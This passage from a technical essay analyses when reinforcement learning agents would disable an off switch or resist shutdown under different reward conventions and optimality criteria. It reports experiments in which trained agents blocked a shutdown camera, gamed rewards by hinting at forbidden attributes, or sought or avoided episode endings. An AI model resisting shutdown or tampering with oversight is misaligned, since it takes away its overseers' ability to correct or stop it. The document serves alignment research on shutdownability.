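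With a residual hazard above 0, the condition holds because each additional step is eventually worth almost nothing. But every policy is then average-optimal, so the theorem doesn't restrict the first action. At q = 0.005, direct calculation shows that the agent disables the switch if at least 80 steps remain, as the bias predicts for long runs.

### A first action that never settles

Suppose the off state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent has to choose once and for all between accepting shutdown and staying on. If it accepts, it receives nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step. If it stays on, it receives a bonus of 0.6 immediately and then 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on.

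| Steps in the run | Total from staying on | Total from accepting | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Stay on |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | Accept |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 | Stay on |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3 | Accept |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4 | Stay on |
| 6 | 4.6 | 5 | Accept |

The pattern continues forever. An agent with a million steps accepts shutdown, and one with a million and one stays on. Both options have a gain of 1, so the average-reward criterion makes no prediction. For a discounting agent with no last step, the advantage of staying on is

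0.6 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 0.6 − γ/(1 + γ),

which is above 0.1 for every γ below 1. The Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore to stay on, and every discounting agent does the same.

For any bonus between 0 and 1, the finite-horizon agent stays on in runs with an odd number of steps and accepts shutdown in runs with an even number. The Blackwell-optimal policy, however, is to stay on only if the bonus is above 0.5, because it depends on the average of the odd and even cases. In the original example, staying on is 0.6 better in odd runs and 0.4 worse in even ones, for an average advantage of 0.1. An agent that thought its run equally likely to last a million steps or a million and one would therefore stay on. A little discounting ends the alternation in long enough runs, as Shapiro's theorem implies. At γ = 0.99, the agent stays on in every run longer than 158 steps.

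The cause is the two-step cycle in the rewards for staying on. In *A Survey of Asymptotic Value-Iteration for Undiscounted Markovian Decision Processes*, Federgruen and Schweitzer (1979) point out that cycles can prevent the best n-step total minus n times the gain from approaching a fixed limit as n grows, contrary to Howard's conjecture. They show that the difference does converge over horizons spaced a suitable number of steps apart. Here that number is two, so the odd horizons agree with one another and so do the even ones.

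They also stress that, without discounting, the limit depends on the terminal values, which are what the agent receives for its state when the run ends. In this example, the terminal values can determine whether staying on or accepting shutdown is better for runs of every length. If the agent receives an additional 1 whenever its run ends just before a payment of 2, staying on is always better by 0.6. If it instead loses 1 whenever its run ends just before a payment of 0, accepting shutdown is always better by 0.4. With discounting, fixed terminal values cannot affect the first action of a sufficiently long run, unless the infinite problem has a tie.

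The alternation doesn't affect the long-run average in this example, but it can in other models. In the published version of their review, Della Vecchia, Di Marco and Jean-Marie (2012) describe a five-state model in which the agent's policy keeps alternating between two options as the rolling horizon lengthens. From three of the states, one policy earns an average of 4 per step and the other earns 3. Slightly lengthening the horizon can therefore permanently lower the agent's average reward.

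The alternation can also occur without a tie in average reward. In one of Piunovskiy's examples, an agent spends a fixed budget. One action uses two units and gives a reward of 2. The other gives slightly more but occasionally uses three units. Only the first is optimal in the corresponding average-reward problem. But if the budget is odd, however large, the second action is best because the agent has a spare unit it can lose.

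### Reward per step and reward on completion

So far, the agent has received a reward for each step of work. Many tasks instead give a single reward when the agent finishes, which reverses how the loss from shutdown changes over the run.

Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a breakdown that ends the run, and operators order the agent to stop immediately with n steps left. If the agent receives 1 per step, it gives up an expected reward of 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) by stopping. If it instead receives 100 for finishing, it gives up 100 × 0.99ⁿ, which is that reward multiplied by its chance of finishing.

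| Steps left | Loss under per-step reward | Loss under completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 90.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.0 |

If defying the order costs 10 and takes no time, the agent with per-step reward defies it when at least 11 steps remain. The agent with completion reward defies it when at most 229 remain. This gives two predictions:

- Under per-step reward, an agent should become more willing to obey an order to stop as its last step approaches.
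- Under completion reward, an agent should become less willing to obey as its chance of finishing rises, until it has secured the reward. After that it loses nothing by stopping.

The second prediction depends on the agent's chance of success rather than on time itself. An agent that discovers halfway through that its task is impossible should accept shutdown at once. The chance of success rises in runs that are still going well, but it doesn't rise on average across all runs, including failed ones, because a well-calibrated agent cannot expect its own estimate to go up. An experimenter who compares early and late shutdown orders should therefore record how likely the agent was to succeed when it received each order.

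Time and progress usually go together, so a good test would vary them separately. One way is to extend the deadline of an agent that already has plenty of time to finish. Under per-step reward, the agent would then lose more by stopping, so it should resist more. Under completion reward, the extension barely changes the chance of success, so it should have little effect on resistance. Another way is to give the shutdown order with the same number of steps left but different amounts of the task done. Rewarding partial work would weaken the prediction for completion reward, since the agent would keep some of its reward after stopping.

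The test also needs an actual order to stop, because a risk of shutdown gives a different result. Suppose the 1% hazard per step comes from the off switch, and the agent can disable the switch in advance by giving up 10 units of reward. Under completion reward, disabling it with n steps remaining raises the expected reward by 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ), before subtracting the 10. This gain shrinks as the work nears its end because the switch has fewer chances to fire, so the agent disables it only if at least 11 steps remain. The same agent could therefore leave a working switch alone near the end and still refuse a direct order to stop. Shutdown tests on language models provide some data on when refusals happen.

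### A one-step horizon as a safeguard

If an agent disables its off switch for the sake of later rewards, one remedy is to train it to ignore them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a broader problem, in which agents learn multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways their designers did not intend. The method trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, equivalent to setting γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward, called approval, based on how much they expect the action to help later. The agent still learns to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer predicts will be good.

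They prove that such an agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but none to influence later states or rewards. It therefore has no incentive to stay on for later reward. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues includes a camera that closely resembles an off switch. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with the other box, the run continues and the agent can collect the reward twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but agents with a one-step horizon and accurate approval did not. When the approval was less accurate, the agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even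 with very inaccurate approval, some horizons were long enough for agents to do the task well but too short for them to learn to block the camera.

The running example has a similar range. Suppose the agent can also make a repair that lowers its reward by 10 for one step and then raises it from 1 to 1.5 per step, with the same 1% hazard throughout. An agent with a rolling horizon makes the repair only if it looks at least 27 steps ahead. After the repair it has more to lose from shutdown, so it disables the switch if it looks at least 43 steps ahead, compared with 52 before the repair. With a horizon of 27 to 42 steps, the agent therefore makes the repair but leaves the switch alone. No such range would exist if the repair needed a longer horizon to be worthwhile than disabling the switch did.

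A short horizon is also a weaker safeguard if the agent adds an estimate of the value of what comes after it. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) calls the choice of this terminal value a critical issue, even though the resulting error shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. In the original example, an agent that looks only 10 steps ahead leaves the switch alone. If it also assigns a value above about 110 to still being on after those 10 steps, it disables the switch.

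Approval can bring back long-term incentives in the same way. If an overseer calculated approval from the reward the agent could go on to collect, then with 1,000 steps left, disabling the switch would score 989 and leaving it alone for one more step would score 979, so a one-step agent would disable it. Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of failure in a task where a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hint at the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and one-step agents did not. But when the approval came from running a fixed copy of the model to the end of the task and scoring its decision, the one-step agents also learned to hint at the nationality.

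The method limits performance because the agent cannot discover good strategies that its overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and which expert observers at first took for a mistake. In the loan task, the one-step agents scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, but lower than the agents that cheated. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests, the one-step agents received less reward than ordinary agents but wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests. A lower measured reward therefore does not always mean worse performance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 but proposed it for much more capable ones.

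*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data released with the original work, agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. One-step agents with ideal approval never tampered and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval predicted by a model trained on examples. The best resulting agent never tampered either, but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the low figure to too little training. The absence of tampering is weak evidence too, since an agent that rarely completes the task may not have learned enough to tamper with the camera.

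A one-step horizon also does not prevent tampering that pays off immediately. In Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a single step could contain a long computer program that disables an off switch. They advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. They also warn that their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model could still carry out a multi-step plan because of other parts of its training.

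## What the agent is paid after shutdown

In the running example, the off state has so far given a reward of 0. Suppose the designer raises this to 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for a step of work, so that the agent loses little by being off. Whether the change works depends on how many times the agent collects the 0.9. Researchers have used three conventions:

- The agent collects the reward on every step forever. Turner and colleagues treat the off state like any other state in this respect.
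- The agent collects the reward once, when it enters the off state. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this convention.
- The agent collects nothing, because the episode ends. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, point out that such an ending is equivalent to a state that gives 0 forever.

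Let Z be the total discounted reward from the off state, counted from the step on which the agent enters it. If the state gives z, then Z is z/(1 − γ) under the first convention, z under the second and 0 under the third. With q = 0, Z affects only the value of leaving the switch alone:

V(leave) = (1 + γpZ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 50.25 + 0.497Z, while disabling the switch is still worth 89, so the agent leaves the switch alone if Z is above 77.9. A reward of 0.78 per step is enough if it continues forever, but a one-time reward has to be a hundred times larger. With the designer's reward of 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth 95.0 if the reward continues forever and 50.7 if the agent receives it once, so the agent accepts the risk of shutdown only in the first case.

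An average-reward agent disables the switch whether it receives a single reward after shutdown or 0.9 per step forever. A single reward has no effect on the gain, however large it is. With 0.9 forever, the gain is 0.9 if the agent allows shutdown and 1 if it disables the switch. A discounting agent that receives 0.9 forever also disables the switch if it is patient enough. It falls 10.9 behind on the step when it disables the switch, and then earns only 0.1 more per step by staying on. The effect is the same as raising the penalty from 10 steps' reward to 109, and it increases the threshold γ* from 0.975 to 0.994.

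### A theorem about goals that fit the training data

The choice of convention matters most for a theorem about trained agents. Turner and colleagues counted all the ways of reassigning rewards among states, but Krakovna and Kramar count only those compatible with training. They assume that a trained agent ends up with its own reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They also assume that the agent's reward function is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training.

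One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. That training fit two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the theorem, the agent is in a new state where one action leads with certainty to the off state. From this new state it can no longer reach any state it visited in training, and all rewards are 0 or more. Suppose the agent can instead go to some state s and keep returning to it forever. The discounted visit count of s is

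v = Σ γ^(t − 1) · P(the agent is in s at step t), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

The proof swaps the rewards of s and the off state. Suppose shutdown is optimal for a reward function that gives r(s) to s and r(off) to the off state. Shutdown is worth γ·r(off). Going to s and returning to it forever is worth at least γ·v·r(s), since no state along the way gives a negative reward. So r(off) is at least v·r(s), and if v is above 1, r(off) is greater than r(s) unless both are 0. After the swap, shutdown is worth only γ·r(s), while going to s is worth at least γ·v·r(off), which is more, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

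The agent visited neither state during training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is still compatible with its training. This follows only if the agent also could not have reached s from the states it visited, a condition they do not list. Otherwise, a large reward at s could have made a different action optimal during training. The condition holds if s is in a separate level of a game, but not if the agent is a robot that could have reached s by opening an unexplored door.

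Suppose n states have a visit count above 1. Swapping the off state's reward with that of any one of these states turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, so each function that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on. No two of the original functions share a partner, because the original can be recovered from the partner. The off state originally had a higher reward than any of the n states, so after the swap, the state with the highest reward among the n is the one that was swapped, and undoing the swap gives back the original function. Staying on is therefore optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, apart from ties. This is at least half of them for one such state and at least 10/11 for ten.

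The condition on the visit count is easy to meet. If the agent first reaches s at step 10 and then stays there,

v = γ⁹ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + … = γ⁹/(1 − γ),

which is above 1 for any γ above about 0.824. At γ = 0.99 it is already 91. The required discount factor rises to about 0.966 if the agent needs 100 steps to reach s, and to about 0.995 if it needs 1,000. It also rises if the agent can't stay in s. An agent that arrives at step 10 and then returns only every tenth step needs γ above about 0.93. As γ rises, more states qualify, so n grows and the guaranteed majority with it.

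### Where the proof needs a single payment

These thresholds are low because the theorem compares many visits to s with a single reward for shutdown. If the off state gives its reward on every step, the agent makes 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits to it, so v would have to exceed 1/(1 − γ) instead of 1. This is impossible because 1/(1 − γ) is the total weight of all future steps. Raising γ doesn't change this, since it increases both v and 1/(1 − γ).

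The first inequality in the proof then becomes r(off) ≥ (1 − γ)·v·r(s). For a state that the agent reaches at step 10 and stays in, (1 − γ)·v is γ⁹, or 0.914 at γ = 0.99. Shutdown can now be optimal even though s has the higher reward. Suppose the off state gives 0.95 per step, s gives 1, and every other state gives 0. Leaving out the common factor γ, shutdown is worth 95 and going to s is worth 91.4. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 100 and going to s worth 86.8. Both reward functions favour shutdown, so the swap no longer turns a reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. If the agent received the off state's reward only once, staying on would be far better in both cases.

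In the earlier example with ten transit states, two final states, and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent received the off state's reward forever, and shutdown was optimal more than a third of the time at every γ below 1. If the agent receives that reward only once, the probability that shutdown is optimal is below 0.01% at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, because the ten transit rewards alone nearly always add up to more than the one shutdown reward.

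Krakovna and Kramar get a result for moderate discount factors largely because they treat the off state differently from Turner and colleagues, who could not get one for immediate shutdown. Both treatments are modelling choices, not facts about real off switches. A single reward for shutdown suits an agent that values being shut down as an event, such as the end of a task. Reward on every step after shutdown suits an agent that values how the world is while it is off, such as one that wants a building to stay quiet. If shutdown ends the episode with no reward, the theorem isn't needed, because shutdown can't be strictly better than staying on when all rewards are nonnegative.

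### Does training leave new situations open?

Thorstad rejects the assumption of a uniform draw, calling it "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward". Suppose a person comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. Her experience with other people's property is enough to make her walk away, and being able to kill the snake or frighten children with it hardly changes that. Under the uniform draw, an artificial agent would walk away with a probability of at most one half, and less with every option added. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent could learn from other cases that it should honour requests to shut down.

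CoinRun itself supports this objection. By the formal definition, the compatible set contains far more than the two goals that Krakovna and Kramar mention, including reward functions that match the original in training but reward standing still or jumping into a pit in new levels. If reward functions were drawn uniformly from this set, most agents would do something like that when the coin moves, but the trained agent ran to the end of the level. Training clearly constrained what it did in a new situation. But training didn't produce the goal that the designers intended, so the example gives little reason to expect that training will teach an agent to accept shutdown.

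The theorem can still be useful when goals are not all equally likely. Suppose training makes each shutdown-favouring goal up to m times as likely as any of its n partners. The chance that the agent learns a goal that favours shutdown is at most m/(m + n). With n = 1,000 and m = 100, this is 9%. With n = 9 and m = 100, it is 92%, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The disagreement is about whether m stays limited as the number of states grows. It would if training gave the agent only a mild preference for the off state over each alternative. If the agent instead learned a general rule about shutdown requests, the rule would make all the partners unlikely at once, and adding more states would not lower the bound.

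Another advantage of the theorem is that using it doesn't require predicting which goal an agent will learn. Many different goals could lead to the same decision about shutdown, so someone who can't predict the goal may still be able to predict the decision. Thorstad also allows that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests for agents to learn how to respond to them, and that this may be an important concern. The remedy would be to include more of that experience. But Thorstad is right that this concern rests on facts about training that the theorem does not supply. *What power seeking theorems do not show* adds that the result concerns shutdown avoidance, and that a further argument is needed to show that agents will seek power over people.

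### Adding a constant to the running rewards

For an agent that runs forever, adding the same constant b to every reward changes the value of every policy by b/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. If shutdown stops the rewards, adding a constant can change the ranking, so the theorem's requirement that rewards be nonnegative is a substantive assumption. De Asis and colleagues note that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end an episode as fast as possible, and that adding a large enough constant makes it optimal to prolong the episode.

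To see this in the running example, let the agent have a third option, pressing the switch itself. This gives 0 on that step and leads to the off state. Now add b to every reward the agent receives while running, including on the step when it presses or disables the switch, and keep the off state at 0. At γ = 0.99 the agent's behaviour goes through three stages as b falls:

- With b above −0.78, it disables the switch.
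- With b between −1.02 and −0.78, it leaves the switch alone.
- With b below −1.02, it presses the switch.

At b = −2, for example, each step of work gives −1. Pressing the switch is worth −2, leaving it alone −50.25, and disabling it −111, so the agent presses the switch. If the off state also gives −2 on every step, the three options are worth −200, −149.75 and −111. These are the original values of 0, 50.25 and 89, each lowered by 200, so the agent disables the switch, as it did with the original values.

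In the example with ten transit states and a single payment for shutdown, the same shift, from rewards uniform between 0 and 1 to rewards uniform between −1 and 0, raises the probability that shutdown is optimal from below 0.01% to above 99.99%. The majority in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem therefore depends on where zero lies on the reward scale.

Engineers sometimes shift rewards for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Reward centring, for example, subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, which can help an agent learn from less experience. If someone subtracted the gain of 1 from the rewards in the running example but left the off state at 0, work would give 0 per step and disabling the switch would give −11, so the agent would not disable the switch at any discount factor.

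To use centring in episodic tasks without changing the best policy, De Asis and colleagues subtract b from every reward except the last, and b/(1 − γ) from the last. This final amount covers the last step and all the steps that the agent would otherwise have spent in the off state. It has no finite value at γ = 1, so for undiscounted episodes they use a second form, which subtracts b only once, at the end. Every policy that finishes then loses the same amount, however long the episode.

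### Death in universal agents

The effect of the reward scale on shutdown was known before either theorem. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied it in AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximises expected reward. Some of its models of the environment are semimeasures, whose probabilities can add up to less than 1. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the only two possible next observations, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions.

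"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that, for a reward-maximising agent, death is equivalent to moving to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Suppose the agent knows its true environment. If rewards are nonnegative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0.

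AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it can never observe its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was none, just as the agent in the running example did when it was unsure of its hazard. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 along the course of action it actually takes, even if the true risk never changes. It may still believe that other actions would kill it, because an agent that always stays away from a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe.

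"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" tentatively suggests using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself further. The paper warns that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The agent would also stop working as soon as it found a way to shut down, however useful its work was, and if the easiest way was to provoke its operators, it would have a reason to do that.

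In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by one of the same researchers, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it is equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and they note that anyone who does read it as death must decide how much utility the agent gets from a history that ends early. In one of their examples, a safe action gives 1 per step, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending everything before the agent collects it. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always acting safely is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If death gave a reward d on every step from then on, the risky policy would be worth 2(1 + d)/3, so it would be better for d above 1/2. If death gave d only once, d would have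 to be above 1.

### Absorbing states in imitation learning

Imitation learning provides evidence that these effects occur in agents that people actually train. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the agent receives more reward when D is higher. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the standard algorithms implicitly gave a reward of 0 after an episode ended. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Another, log D, is always negative, so it encourages the agent to finish early.

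They illustrate the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2, then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1. With a fully trained discriminator and the positive reward, the two steps of the expert's route give about 0.30 and 0.48, and the step back gives almost nothing. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.77, but looping once before finishing is worth 1.06, and looping forever is worth even more. The agent prefers the expert's route only if γ is below about 0.73, so whether it ever finishes depends on both the discount factor and the value of ending the episode.

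In one experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and learned nothing about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, a simulated robot that has to hop without falling over, because staying upright made the episode last longer. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, where the aim was to finish quickly, the positive reward hurt performance, and the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour even with 600 demonstrations.

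A reward that can take either sign doesn't solve the problem by itself. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents then commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. They fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the absorbing state, based on whether and when the expert reached it. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot arm tasks from noisy human demonstrations. They also tried adding the absorbing state's total, γr/(1 − γ), as a single sum at the end of the episode, which is mathematically equivalent but was much less stable.

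These agents avoided or sought the end of an episode, but none had been ordered to shut down. The experiments still show that an unstated reward of 0 at the end can make a trained agent more likely to do either, without anyone intending it.

### Conventions and criteria

The table applies the payment conventions to the original off-switch decision, with p = 0.01, c = 10 and q = 0. The agent can leave the switch alone or disable it, but cannot press it. If q were above 0, the average-reward criterion would yield no prediction in any row.

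| Reward in the off state | Discounted | Average reward | Blackwell | Finite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the episode ends | Disables if γ is above 0.975 | Disables | Disables | Disables with 52 or more steps left |
| 0.9, once | Disables if γ is above 0.975 | Disables | Disables | Disables with 53 or more steps left |
| 100, once | Disables if γ is above 0.992 | Disables | Disables | Disables with 178 or more steps left |
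| 0.9 on every step | Disables if γ is above 0.994 | Disables | Disables | Disables with 197 or more steps left |
| 1 on every step | Leaves the switch alone | No prediction | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

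## Reinforcement learning agents trained in episodes with restarts

Most reinforcement learning experiments divide an agent's experience into runs called episodes. When an episode ends, the software returns the environment to a starting state and training continues. The agent therefore starts again after a shutdown, but this affects what it learns only if the training algorithm counts the reward it collects after the restart.

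Most leading algorithms maximise discounted reward, but researchers usually judge the results by total or average reward, as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*. The discount factor then becomes a setting to tune. In Swimmer, a task with a simulated swimming robot, the standard soft actor-critic algorithm does poorly at the default of γ = 0.99 and succeeds only after careful tuning.

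This kind of tuning can change whether an agent disables its off switch. If episodes in the running example last 1,000 steps, an agent with γ = 0.95 leaves the switch alone and scores about 100 per episode, while an agent with γ = 0.99 disables it on the first step and scores 989. An engineer who chooses the discount factor with the best score therefore chooses the agent that disables its switch. With 30-step episodes, leaving the switch alone scores 26 and disabling it scores 19, so the engineer chooses the agent with γ = 0.95. Choosing γ by score amounts to using the finite-horizon criterion, with the length of the evaluation as the horizon.

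### What a time limit teaches

*Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, and it is truncated when time runs out although the agent could have gone on.

Whether an episode ends in termination or truncation affects how the agent learns. A typical algorithm estimates the value of a state as the reward received there plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. After a termination, it sets the next value to 0. After a truncation, it uses an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. *rl-triton* (2026), a software library for these calculations, follows the same rule. *Gymnasium* gives the example of a racing car that stops after a fixed number of laps. If the stop is a termination, the agent should plan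 for exactly that many laps, whereas with a truncation it learns to drive as if the race would continue.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared three kinds of agent in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted three steps. Two of the agents treated the time limit as an ending. The one that could see how much time remained went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed where it was. The other, which could not see this, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. The third agent estimated future value at the time limit and learned to head for the more valuable goal.

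The same three treatments can lead to different decisions about an off switch. The table shows each one applied to the running example with γ = 0.99, a cost of 10, and episodes of 50 steps. The switch still counts as a termination.

| Treatment of the 50-step limit | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of disabling it | Decision at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ending, with a clock | 31.9 | 28.5 | Leaves it alone |
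| An ending, without a clock | 28.5 | 22.8 | Leaves it alone |
| A cut-off, with future value estimated | 50.25 | 89 | Disables it |

Without a clock, the agent learns that the episode could end at any step. After disabling the switch, it would spend 49 steps in the disabled state, and the episode would end on one of them, so it would estimate a 2% chance of ending at each step. The figures in that row assume that the agent learns from one step at a time. When the algorithm estimates future value at the limit, the agent doesn't learn that it is stopped there, and it disables the switch as if it could run forever. With 1,000-step episodes, all three agents disable the switch at the first step.

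An agent trained in short episodes can also keep acting as if it had no time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, the one-legged robot mentioned earlier, in episodes of only 200 steps while estimating future value at the limit. The robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another experiment, an agent with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance, since the fall that followed did not reduce its reward.

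*Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that common simulated robots have a default limit of 1,000 steps, and that researchers often overlook or fail to document how they handle it. In that study, treating the limit as a cut-off significantly improved performance, particularly for robots that often reached it. Predicting what an agent has learned about being stopped therefore requires knowing how the limit was handled, as well as the agent's γ and episode length.

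### Recording a shutdown as a time limit

A designer could also remove the incentive to disable the switch by having the training algorithm record every shutdown as a truncation and fill in the value the agent would have had if it had kept working. The value of leaving the switch alone then satisfies V = 1 + γV, whether or not the switch fires, so it equals 1/(1 − γ). Disabling the switch is worth −10 + γ/(1 − γ), which is 11 less. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone at every discount factor, because the training algorithm counts no loss from shutdown.

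This resembles safe interruptibility, which Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016 and which *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) summarises. Operators interrupt the agent by temporarily imposing another policy, and the agent uses a learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, that keeps these interruptions from distorting its final policy. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available in the next state, even if the interruption forces the agent to take a different one.

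Leike and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world in 2017. An agent trained with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while an agent trained with A2C, which makes actions more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow, learned to resist it.

Thornley and colleagues object that the method does not work with policy-gradient algorithms such as A2C. They add that it only ensures that training never rewards avoiding shutdown, so an agent could still generalise badly and resist shutdown after training. The off-switch example also shows that an agent that gives no weight to shutdown has no reason to keep the switch working. It would take an action that happened to break the switch if that action earned slightly more reward.

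### A restart after ten unpaid steps

Now suppose the agent does count what happens after a restart. When the switch fires, the agent is off for 10 steps, receives no reward, and then returns to the working state, so the off state is no longer absorbing. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it keeps moving between working and off, so both states belong to one recurrent class.

The long-run reward per step, or gain, is the expected reward in one cycle divided by the expected length of the cycle. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this ratio, reward divided by time, for actions of varying length. A cycle contains 100 steps of work on average and 10 steps off, so the gain from leaving the switch alone is 100/110, or 0.909.

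With q = 0, disabling the switch has a gain of 1. An average-reward agent still disables the switch whatever the one-time loss of reward, but it would now give up at most 0.091 of reward per step to keep the switch disabled. If the off state were permanent, the agent would give up as much as 1 per step. In general, if the agent is off for D steps, it will give up at most pD/(1 + pD) per step.

| Steps off before the restart | Gain from leaving the switch alone | Highest continuing charge, average reward | Highest one-time cost at γ = 0.99 |
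|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | None |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 48.7 |
| No restart | 0 | 1 | 48.7 |

If the agent expects to restart after 10 steps, the threshold discount factor rises from 0.975 to about 0.992, so a discounting agent with γ = 0.99 would leave the switch alone at the usual cost of 10. If the restart took 1,000 steps, the same agent would behave almost exactly as if shutdown were permanent, because it gives so little weight to reward that far away.

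The restart also breaks the tie under average reward when the residual hazard q is above 0. Suppose that each restart repairs the switch, so the agent has to give up reward to disable it again. If it gives up 10 units each time and q = 0.001, each cycle brings a total reward of 990 over 1,011 steps. That is a gain of 0.979, which is higher than the 0.909 from leaving the switch alone, so the agent disables it. At q = 0.005 the gain from disabling is 0.900, so the agent leaves the switch alone. At that hazard, an average-reward agent with restarts will give up at most 8.2 units to disable the switch, whereas a bias-optimal agent facing permanent shutdown would have given up as many as 100.

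If the switch instead stays disabled after a restart, the agent loses reward for disabling it only once, which does not affect its long-run average reward. Operators who restart an agent without checking its off switch therefore lose most of this benefit.

### The models that average-reward algorithms assume

Guarantees for average-reward algorithms usually apply only to environments without a permanent off state that the agent can avoid. Adamczyk and colleagues assume that every stationary policy produces a communicating chain, in which every state can be reached from every other. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) write that convergence typically requires a communicating model. Their results extend to weakly communicating models, which may also contain states that are transient under every policy.

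With a permanent off state and q = 0, the running example fails even the weaker condition, because the agent can't leave either the off state or the disabled state. If q is above 0, the model is weakly communicating, but only because every run ends in the off state. With a restart that repairs the switch and q above 0, the agent can get from any state to any other. The usual guarantees therefore don't cover the first case, where the average-reward criterion predicts that an agent will accept any one-time loss of reward to avoid shutdown, although Yu and Heidt's work on multichain models is an exception.

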